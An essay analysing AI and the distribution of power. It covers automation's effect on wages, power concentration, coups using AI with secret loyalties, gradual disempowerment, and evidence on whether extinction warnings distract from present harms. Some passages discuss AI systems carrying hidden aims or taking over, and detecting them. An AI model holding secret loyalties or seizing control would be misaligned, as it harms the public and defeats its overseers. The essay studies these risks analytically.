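If justice requires human control, the chance of a just outcome is the chance that people keep control multiplied by the chance that they then use it justly. If these chances are 90 and 20 per cent, the chance of a just outcome is 18 per cent. Alignment research that raised the chance of keeping control to 95 per cent would increase this only to 19 per cent, while political reform that raised the chance of just use to 30 per cent would increase it to 27 per cent. But if the two chances were instead 30 and 60 per cent, the chance of a just outcome would again be 18 per cent, and doubling the chance of keeping control would double it to 36 per cent.

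Nobody knows the real figures, or how much a given sum of money would change either. The two also affect each other. Competition between powerful companies can make loss of control more likely, and obedient AI can make it easier for a few people to keep power from everyone else. The necessity argument shows that some alignment work is needed if people build very capable AI, because a just outcome becomes impossible as the chance of keeping control approaches zero. It doesn't show how much is needed, or that alignment work should come before work on deciding who controls the AI.

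## How automation could fix the distribution of wealth and power

If alignment research succeeded and AI systems did what the people in charge of them wanted, those people would have less to fear from disobedient subordinates. If AI also did most of the work, they would have less to fear from strikes and uprisings too, and whoever held wealth and power at the time might keep them.

This fear depends on a chain of events:

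1. AI takes over most of the work that employers now pay people to do.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI, data centres and robots.
3. Governments raise most of their money from those owners, so they depend less on everyone else.
4. Rulers and executives need fewer people to cooperate with them.
5. Those who are ahead use their advantage to prevent change, and the result is lock-in.

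If the chain holds, people who care only about the distant future have a strong reason to care who owns AI this decade, and people who care only about present injustice should worry about the transition too, because it could be the last chance to correct that injustice. Politics could interrupt the later steps in the chain, even if technology brings about the early ones.

Wealth and power are already distributed very unequally. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a group that gives careers advice, reports that more than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. But no company earns even 1 per cent of the world's income, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, so a world in which a handful of people made every important decision would be new.

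### What happens to wages when machines need no workers

British workers waited decades for their share of the gains from the Industrial Revolution, but their wages did catch up. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give the standard economic explanation. Capital, meaning tools, machines and buildings, needs labour to be useful. A third hammer isn't much use to a person with two hands, so as capital accumulates, each addition earns less, while labour becomes relatively scarcer and better paid. Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that the savings of the rich tend to make inequality grow without limit. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital can't easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

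They think he will be right about the future, because once robots can swing hammers, a shortage of workers will no longer limit how many hammers can be used. Owners could then keep adding robots and hammers without lowering the return on each one. Wages would no longer rise as capital accumulates, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 55 and owners 45. AI then raises output to 1,000, but the labour share falls from 55 per cent to 5 per cent. Total wages fall from 55 to 50, while the owners' income rises from 45 to 950. If the government took 100, a tenth of output, from the owners and gave it to workers, workers would have 150, nearly three times their original income, and owners would still have 850, about 19 times theirs.

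The old economy produced only 100 in total, so nobody could have given workers an extra 100. In the new economy, which is ten times as rich, that transfer would cost the owners about a tenth of their income. Automation makes sharing much cheaper, but whether workers get the transfer is still a political question. Without it, they are slightly poorer than before.

### The intelligence curse

The same figures show why a government might lose interest in its workers. If it taxes all income at 30 per cent, its total revenue rises from 30 to 300, but its revenue from wages falls from 16.5 to 15. Workers' share of all taxes therefore falls from 55 per cent to 5 per cent.

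Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that needs skilled and healthy taxpayers has selfish reasons to pay for schools and hospitals. A government funded by oil can neglect its people, and Drago and Laine fear that governments funded by AI would do the same. This could happen without leaders becoming crueller, because their incentives would change.

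Some history supports them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after about two generations. The evidence for an oil "resource curse" is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. This is some comfort to the minority of the world's people who live in strong democracies.

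Pensioners are another problem for the theory. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend large sums on them because they vote and younger voters expect to grow old. So people can keep political influence after they stop being economically useful. Nobody knows whether this would still be true if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

### Four kinds of power

Money is only one kind of power. The sociologist Michael Mann identified four sources of power, and each has so far depended on the cooperation of many people.

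| Source of power | Whose cooperation it has required | What AI might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Workers and customers | Produce goods, manage firms and choose what to buy |
| Military | Soldiers who obey | Operate weapons and gather intelligence |
| Political | Officials, police and taxpayers | Run offices, enforce rules and generate revenue |
| Ideological | Teachers, writers, clergy and their audiences | Produce and select what people read and hear |

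People who have a lot of one kind of power often have little of another, like a billionaire with no soldiers or a general with no popular following. AI could make all four kinds of power easier to hold without other people's help, and could do so at about the same time.

80,000 Hours describes three routes from automation to extreme power concentration. Someone could seize control of an institution such as a government. A company or country could become so rich that existing institutions could no longer restrain it. Or the powerful could make it harder for the public to understand what is happening and organise against it. The third route probably wouldn't be enough alone, but it would make the other two easier.

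In the guide's invented example, AI companies gain power through money, politics and information, without a coup. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as people. Fearing China, the American government puts all AI development under a council, on which Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 almost all the advice and news people get comes through systems that quietly favour the two companies, whose executives could seize power openly but don't need to.

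Each stage of this scenario is plausible because it relies on motives people already have. But the scenario has many stages, and it assumes that rival companies, foreign governments and suspicious officials all fail to get advice from anywhere else.

### AI-enabled coups

A coup is the most direct way AI could lock in who holds power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could let a very small group, perhaps even one person, take over a government that would be safe today, because the plotters would no longer need willing soldiers and officials. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to a leader rather than the law, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems.

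No AI-enabled coup has happened, so the evidence comes from ordinary coups. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power when other forces chose not to intervene, but that mature democracies almost never have coups. If that is because a plotter would have to win over so many people, AI could make these democracies much less safe. If it is because officials and soldiers believe in the constitution, the danger grows only as AI replaces them. Armed forces would have to give AI a lot of authority before the danger became serious, though they might do so to compete with a rival power.

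It's also unclear how easily the head of an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty. In the discussion under *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compared this to a hospital's chief executive trying to get staff to poison patients he disliked. The commenter argued that Sam Altman would have to replace OpenAI's alignment team with extremely competent people who were loyal to him, then keep the secret for months. He already struggles, the commenter said, to stop his alignment researchers from quitting, criticising him and founding competitors. Others replied that Stalin rose by appointing loyal people, that each step of a plot could look harmless, and that a whole company might favour itself over the rest of the world.

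The commenter's argument about a lone executive is persuasive today, but it relies on human staff who might refuse. It becomes weaker if a company hands alignment work over to AI, though the commenter doubted that anybody would have the necessary permissions even then.

Davidson points out that a coup using AI closely resembles a takeover by AI. In both cases extremely capable systems seize power, and the difference is whose aims they serve. Checking systems for hidden aims would therefore help against both, so people on both sides of the dispute have a reason to want it.

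### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future that could come about without anyone plotting it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, they argue, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps even more because these systems need people to function. Consumers can get coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want to earn a living, and they can pay for it mainly because they work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers' share of national income has stayed around 60 per cent for more than a century.

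Once AI can do a job better than people, competition pushes them out of it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Employers also have to pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but not for software. People stop training for jobs that may vanish, which gives employers more reason to use AI. The companies that gain can spend their money on influencing laws and public opinion, so attempts to protect people's role meet growing resistance.

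The result could be *relative disempowerment*, in which people live well but have less and less influence over what the economy does, or *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to afford necessities because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and materials. In the earlier example, workers had 150 after the government's transfer. If land had become ten times as expensive, that 150 would buy only as much land as 15 did before.

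Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, an idea that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile personality called Sydney, users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training text of later models. Although nobody chose this outcome, some models from other companies now adopt the same personality with little prompting. The episode did little harm.

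In this account, even owners could lose power, because their systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for them to oversee. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Changing who owns the systems wouldn't be enough either, if the new owners had to compete in the same way.

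They admit that society's dependence on people is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence", which also makes their theory hard to test. Aligned AI systems might warn people about what was happening and help them agree to stop it, but people often fail to solve problems they understand. For example, many countries still burn coal even though their governments know it warms the climate.

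### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) connects present harm to catastrophe more directly. Most people who write about existential risk from AI imagine a *decisive* event, such as a sudden takeover. Kasirzadeh adds *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. A disturbance spreads through connected systems, feedback amplifies it, and beyond some threshold a small shock has enormous effects. The loss of one power station can bring down an electrical grid in this way.

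In Kasirzadeh's imagined 2040, fake videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible and criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. Mass surveillance has spread in democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. Critics of AI already complain about milder versions of all of these. If she is right, work on present harm also reduces existential risk, as Müller and Spielkamp argue.

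Her scenario shows how a collapse could happen, but not how likely it is. Societies also recover from terrible shocks, as much of Europe did after 1945. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, finds that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is harder to defend in a collapsing society, since data centres need a working grid and chip factories need international trade. Her scenario is a reason to take present harm seriously, but it gives less support to the idea that those who are powerful now will stay powerful, because it may end with nobody in control.

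### How long a new order could last

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs list the pressures that usually ended past tyrannies and explain how AI could remove each one. These include the need for other people's cooperation, competition from foreign rivals, and the deaths of dictators. Rivals could overtake a badly run country unless its lead in AI kept growing. 80,000 Hours adds that a government run by AI systems might keep serving a dead dictator's wishes.

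Nobody has shown that AI systems could preserve one set of aims for centuries as newer systems replaced older ones. People who fear loss of control doubt that anyone could do it for even a decade. The most durable kind of lock-in would therefore require extremely good alignment, which is one of the strongest reasons for alignment researchers to care who will use their work.

Today's rich may not be the ones who benefit from automation. *Against the Permanent Underclass* compares them to Roman senators, who used slave labour to outcompete free smallholders. Many smallholders fell into debt and became tenants, and fourth-century law bound many such tenants to the land. But by the eighth century, the military men the senators had relied on to protect the system had replaced them as the ruling class throughout the old western empire. The essay suggests that AI systems, or whoever commands them,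 could likewise displace today's capitalists, and that visible wealth could make a person a target.

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti imagines the state taking over the AI companies. States that respect property have done better than states that confiscate it, but Borretti argues this is because people are necessary to create wealth. Once they aren't needed, a government loses less by confiscating property.

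These arguments should worry anybody who hopes that getting rich before the transition will keep them safe, but they don't offer much comfort to everyone else. Even after the senators lost their position, many of the tenants' descendants were still unfree under the new lords.

### Whether a little generosity would be enough

Some people think unequal ownership wouldn't matter much in a world with plenty for everybody. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this case cheerfully. It treats rule by oligarchs as a narrow range of outcomes between human extinction and unlimited wealth, and argues that ordinary people would be fine even then. Because Dario Amodei of Anthropic has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, the essay says, their worst case is "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

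Some arithmetic supports the joke. In the earlier example, automation cost workers 5 in wages and left owners with 950. If the owners of a tenth of the capital gave away a tenth of their income, their gifts would total 9.5, nearly twice what the workers lost.

Laine is more pessimistic and argues that capital would matter more than ever. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, another essay on the same blog, explains his argument that nobody could rise by working or founding a company, because AI would do both. Everyone would get equally good investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and keep their relative sizes. A person's place would depend on what their family owned before the transition. Laine accepts that everybody might live comfortably, but he fears that people without capital could no longer change anything.

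Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). They put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for ownership of public companies. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. With full automation, income inequality could settle at about 0.95, and it would keep rising if the rich saved more or earned better returns. If one family's wealth grows by 20 per cent a year and another's by 15 per cent, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's grows more than eightfold in 50 years.

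Poor countries would face a harsher version of this. They have been able to catch up by combining imported machines with underused labour, but that strategy would stop working once labour had no special value. A tax on American AI companies could make every American rich and do nothing for Kenyans, who have no vote in American elections. For people who care about global injustice, this is probably the most important part of the argument.

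Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, responds to Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global, progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Labour's share would fall to zero only if machines replaced people in almost all work. If customers still wanted human nurses or musicians and spent much of their new wealth on them, workers could keep a substantial share. Trammell and Patel themselves say labour's share could even rise if some important work still required people.

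Trammell and Patel argue that a tax on capital should be global because owners can move their capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and sends all new investment to one of them after the other raises its tax. The low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade if the return is 5 per cent a year, and within a year if it is 100 per cent. Still, Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier in other ways while democracy lasts, because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than earnings. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* also calls it fairly likely that governments would step in, since voters who oppose wealth taxes now might feel differently if the very rich were immortal and did no work.

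Much of this disagreement comes from assumptions about what would survive the transition. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that people in such debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the idea that today's shares will buy galaxies, and blames it on a lack of imagination. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* answers a scenario in which some people buy up others' claims to galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass that is rich by today's standards. It objects that the ability to sell these claims is "a design choice, not a law of nature". This is a good point about property in general, because people write property laws and can change them.

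Whether riches would be enough depends on what people are owed. A moon from Amodei would be enough if justice means that everyone has plenty, but not if it means having a say in how society works or getting redress for a past wrong.

### What founders' pledges are worth

Amodei made his pledge through Giving What We Can, which asks people to commit part of their income or wealth to charity, and Anthropic's founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their wealth. These pledges are some evidence of what the founders intend, because people who only wanted to be rich would probably not make them in public. But such pledges are voluntary, and they give no evidence about owners who have made none. They also concern money, so a founder could keep them and still decide alone what the company's models do.

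OpenAI's history is better evidence, because the company built its promise into its legal structure. Its early investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to a nonprofit. If a stake grew a thousandfold, the nonprofit would get nine-tenths of it. At the end of 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to change this structure. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, written soon afterwards, quotes one investor as saying there was a lot of talk about removing the cap. The company completed the change in October 2025, removing the cap and giving the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI reduced its promise just as the promise was becoming valuable, though the nonprofit's shares may still be worth a fortune.

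Other promises would be paid for with someone else's money. Elon Musk has called for a "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government". In *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity. Here's Why*, Santens, who has campaigned full-time for a basic income since 2013, says that the growing agreement among AI's builders has accomplished very little.

### Reasons to expect power to stay spread out

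Several companies are competing to build the best AI, and *Against the Permanent Underclass* notes that recent leads have often not lasted long. If this continues, customers will keep getting better systems and no company will be able to dictate terms. The main threat is that one company might automate its own research, improve very quickly and leave the others behind. Nobody knows how strong that effect would be.

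Competition prevents one company from dominating, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it also drives firms to replace people. It can also make loss of control more likely, though 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether concentrated power would increase or reduce the other risks from AI overall.

Open models, which anybody can download and run, put AI into more hands, but running them requires chips. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A person with a free model and one computer can do more than before, but far less than a company that runs millions of copies. The same figures also suggest that no single company could easily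 act alone, because these companies need one another.

Elections still work in many countries, and voters have noticed the issue. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that in May Senator Elizabeth Warren called for new taxes on wealth and data centres, citing Silicon Valley's own warnings about a "permanent underclass". That week New York's lawmakers passed a tax on second homes worth more than $5 million. The tax shows that anger at the rich can still change the law, but it is tiny compared with the transfers that full automation would require.

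Voters might lose this power along with their jobs. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. Trammell and Patel reply that the ability to cause destruction can also give people power, and that AI may spread this ability widely. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now get from the gym. Similarly, a society could deliberately keep power widespread after work has stopped doing so. The comparison is helpful, but destructive power is a worrying substitute for useful work, because a government that feared its citizens could easily use that fear to justify watching all of them.

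Automation may also be slow. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. That could leave decades in which to change the law. But in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for some time as AI spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. If that happened, voters would see the least need for new rules while their pay was still rising, even though that is when they would have the most power to write them.

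## Whether one concern takes attention and money from the other

If voters have only a limited time in which to write rules for AI, it matters whether warnings about extinction are using up that time. The distraction hypothesis combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about the harm AI does now.
- Legislators who work on catastrophic risk pass fewer or weaker laws against present harm.
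- The donors and researchers who turn to AI safety would otherwise have worked on present harm.
- Talk of catastrophe lets AI companies and their allies decide which problems governments discuss.

The first three claims depend on what would have happened otherwise, so a falling share of attention doesn't prove them. Suppose spending on present harm rises from $8 million to $20 million while spending on all AI risks rises from $10 million to $100 million. The share for present harm falls from 80 to 20 per cent, but the amount more than doubles. Fear of catastrophe would have taken money from work on present harm only if that work would otherwise have received more than $20 million.

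### What headlines about extinction do to public concern

The best evidence is on the claim about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all and hypotheses registered in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

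Each experiment had four groups. One read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, one about AI's present harms, and one about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Each of the first three groups saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, or their impact.

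The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi also adjusted the P-values upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses, three or four of which would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
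|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
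| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harm, and in the first study they slightly increased it. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

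The only result that favours the distraction hypothesis is the fall of 0.42 in the second study. Its adjusted P-value is just above 0.05, which is a weak reason to dismiss it. A better reason for doubt is that the third study, which was larger, did not find a fall. Its estimate of +0.11, with an unadjusted P-value of 0.45, implies a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. Unlike the third study, the second included Britons and had each person rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind instead of all of them. The effect might appear only under those conditions, but chance is a simpler explanation.

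The experiment's design has limits that matter more than this one number. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, but the critics worry about the effect of years of coverage. Because the control group read nothing, the experiment can't separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of reading about AI. A rating scale also lets people give every concern a high score, while an editor with one front page or a committee with one free afternoon has to choose. The first two studies asked for rankings, which force a choice, but the paper's test of the distraction hypothesis relies on the ratings. All three studies also came before AI agents had broken into a real company, and headlines about an actual attack might have a different effect.

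*Nature* and most other critics worried mainly about institutions, which this experiment did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it does not show what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

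### Which harms recent laws address

Early evidence about legislation went against the distraction hypothesis. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses, although he issued it at the height of publicity about the risk of extinction from AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, but anyone can check these examples. They are weaker evidence than they look, because legislators had already spent months on the bill that Newsom vetoed.

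Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, which found that Google searches on AI ethics had held steady or grown and that foundations were still funding work on it. The review offered useful evidence against the worst predictions, but it covered only a few months after the first open letters, too short a time for most budgets or laws to change.

The laws since then are a better test. The table sorts ten prominent measures. Nine began to apply or were signed by governors between January 2025 and January 2026, and the tenth is the EU's amendment of July 2026. The table leaves out many narrower laws.

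| Law | What it does | Present harm or frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, first duties (2025) | Bans practices such as social scoring; makes developers of the most capable models assess risks including loss of control | Both |
| EU amendment (2026) | Postpones duties for "high-risk" uses; bans AI for making intimate images without consent | Present harm |
| California SB 53 | Makes large developers publish plans for catastrophic risk and report serious incidents | Frontier risk |
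| California SB 243 | Requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk of suicide | Present harm |
| California AB 316 | Stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | Both |
| New York RAISE Act | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Frontier risk |
| New York companion law | Requires chatbots to detect talk of suicide and to remind users they are not human | Present harm |
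| New York pricing law | Makes sellers disclose prices set by algorithm from personal data | Present harm |
| Illinois therapy law | Forbids AI systems to provide therapy | Present harm |
| Illinois employment law | Forbids employers to use AI that discriminates | Present harm |

Six of the ten laws address present harm, two address frontier risk and two address both. California and New York each passed a law on frontier risk and laws on chatbots in the same year, so work on one concern did not prevent work on the other. But the count is a poor guide to how strong each law is. The frontier laws mostly require companies to publish and report information, while some of the laws on present harm forbid conduct.

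The critics' best example is the EU's amendment, which postponed the "high-risk" duties to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover AI used in hiring, credit and policing, where critics of present injustice have most of their evidence. The duties for the most capable models, which address catastrophe, had already begun to apply in August 2025. But the reasons given for the delay were unfinished technical standards and Europe's competitiveness. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, had asked for a two-year pause on both sets of duties. They got a delay only for the high-risk duties, and fear of extinction doesn't explain why.

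Something similar happened in California in the autumn of 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have required human review when employers used AI to discipline or dismiss people. He objected that the bill restricted businesses too broadly, and business groups had opposed it for the same reason.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed stopping the states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, which would have blocked rules on both chatbots and catastrophic risks. Child-safety, civil rights and AI safety groups all fought the proposal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, had once believed the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's study appeared, he said he had been wrong about both policy and public opinion, because the two coalitions had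 often benefited from each other even though they were unwilling to work together.

### Where the money goes

The funding gap is large and growing. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

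Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose funding adds up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals are rough, because Manifund estimated some of the figures and counted some money twice when one funder gave through another. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation said in June that it was finalising safety grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

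On the other side, Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced a joint programme by ten American foundations, covering democracy, work, education, the arts and security. The foundations committed the $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year if spent evenly. The first round was much smaller, with $8 million for the first grantees and $10 million set aside for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The AI Now Institute and DAIR, two of the critics' best-known research groups, received $500,000 each.

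European sums are smaller still. The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million to public interest groups since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

In 2026, Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit about ten times what Humanity AI would spend in an average year. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, is larger than Humanity AI's average yearly spending. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because foundations also fund work on policing, labour rights and journalism that deals with AI but isn't labelled as AI work. Neither total includes spending by universities and governments.

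Even a tenfold funding gap wouldn't show that safety took money from other work, because that depends on what the donors would have funded instead. Coefficient Giving's other large programmes include global health and farm animal welfare, both of which it is also expanding this year. Without a concern for AI risk, it would more likely have funded malaria nets than audits of hiring software. People who care about the worst off may still object to its choice to fund AI safety, but they would be objecting on behalf of people with malaria.

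Fear of extinction may have brought money to work on present harms. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that in December 2023 the Omidyar Network announced $30 million specifically to put immediate AI risks ahead of existential ones. That purpose suggests the funding was a response to the debate about existential risk. It is unclear how much of Humanity AI's $500 million has a similar origin.

The two kinds of funding also overlap. Manifund reports that Jaan Tallinn, one of the longest-standing funders of work on existential risk, counts among his priorities liability laws and labelling requirements, which critics of present harm also want. Company money also goes to both sides. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes $40.5 million in grants to 208 American community organisations, with another $50 million promised for 2026.

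Researchers are probably easier to divert than donors. Someone who can test a model for hidden goals can often test it for racial bias too. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to offer higher salaries to compete for talent, and a public-interest group with $500,000 would find it hard to match them. This is the most plausible way safety money could directly weaken work on present harm. Measuring the effect would require tracking researchers' careers and the jobs they turned down.

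### Two groups of researchers who rarely work together

The existing measurements concern who works with whom. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both.

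They then examined collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, and found that 83.1 per cent of the collaborations were within one camp. By their figures, about 47 in every 100 collaborations were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between one of each. If researchers had chosen their partners without regard to camp, about half of the collaborations would have been between the camps. The links between the camps depend on very few people and papers, with 5 per cent of the papers accounting for more than 85 per cent of the links.

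The division is real, but probably less sharp than this suggests. By the same keyword method, 51 per cent of those 4,564 authors had a mixed record. The percentages add up only if the calculation excludes these authors or assigns each to one side, and they are the people most likely to connect the two sides. The study also covers only conferences on machine learning, language, and AI safety and ethics. Much work on present harm appears in law and social science journals, and much alignment research never goes to a conference.

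The most useful finding on the distraction hypothesis is that the two camps published almost the same number of papers at these conferences while money for safety grew quickly. Ethics research clearly was not pushed out, though it might have grown faster without competition. The separation between the camps may still do harm. Roytburg and Miller note that both study how to explain a model's decisions and how people can supervise it, so they may be solving the same problems twice.

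### Whether talk of catastrophe serves the companies

People on the left and right both accuse AI companies of benefiting from fear, but in different ways. On the left, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue in AlgorithmWatch's position paper that companies like to discuss distant risks because these don't threaten their business. They reason that profits will continue if AI stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't, and that meanwhile the company looks responsible and avoids blame for the harm it does today. On the right, David Sacks accuses Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, meaning it uses fear to obtain rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

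A company that wants to avoid blame should lobby against regulation, while a company that wants to shut out competitors should lobby for it.

Fear of catastrophe can lead to rules that cost AI companies money now, such as testing before release, liability for accidents, or a pause. A company that expected to make billions from its next model would lose far more from a six-month pause than from most rules on bias. This weakens the argument that executives talk about extinction only to avoid regulation and protect profits, because the risk of extinction gives regulators a reason to close their companies down.

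Swoboda and colleagues break the left's charge into parts and find each weak. One part is that talk of extinction attracts investment. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but they attribute both the investment and the fear of extinction to the success of ChatGPT. Another part is that talk of extinction lets executives dominate the debate, but executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have dominated debates by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues concede that talk of extinction could work as a tactic if a company discussed only future systems and dismissed present harm, though they doubt that companies often do this.

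Companies' lobbying is better evidence than their executives' statements. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. This request is the best evidence for regulatory capture, since a licence usually burdens a large company less than a new one. But in the same period, as TIME reported, OpenAI was telling European officials that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. That would have spared it duties meant to prevent present harm. So at least one company publicly warned about the future while privately resisting rules on present harm, much as the critics say.

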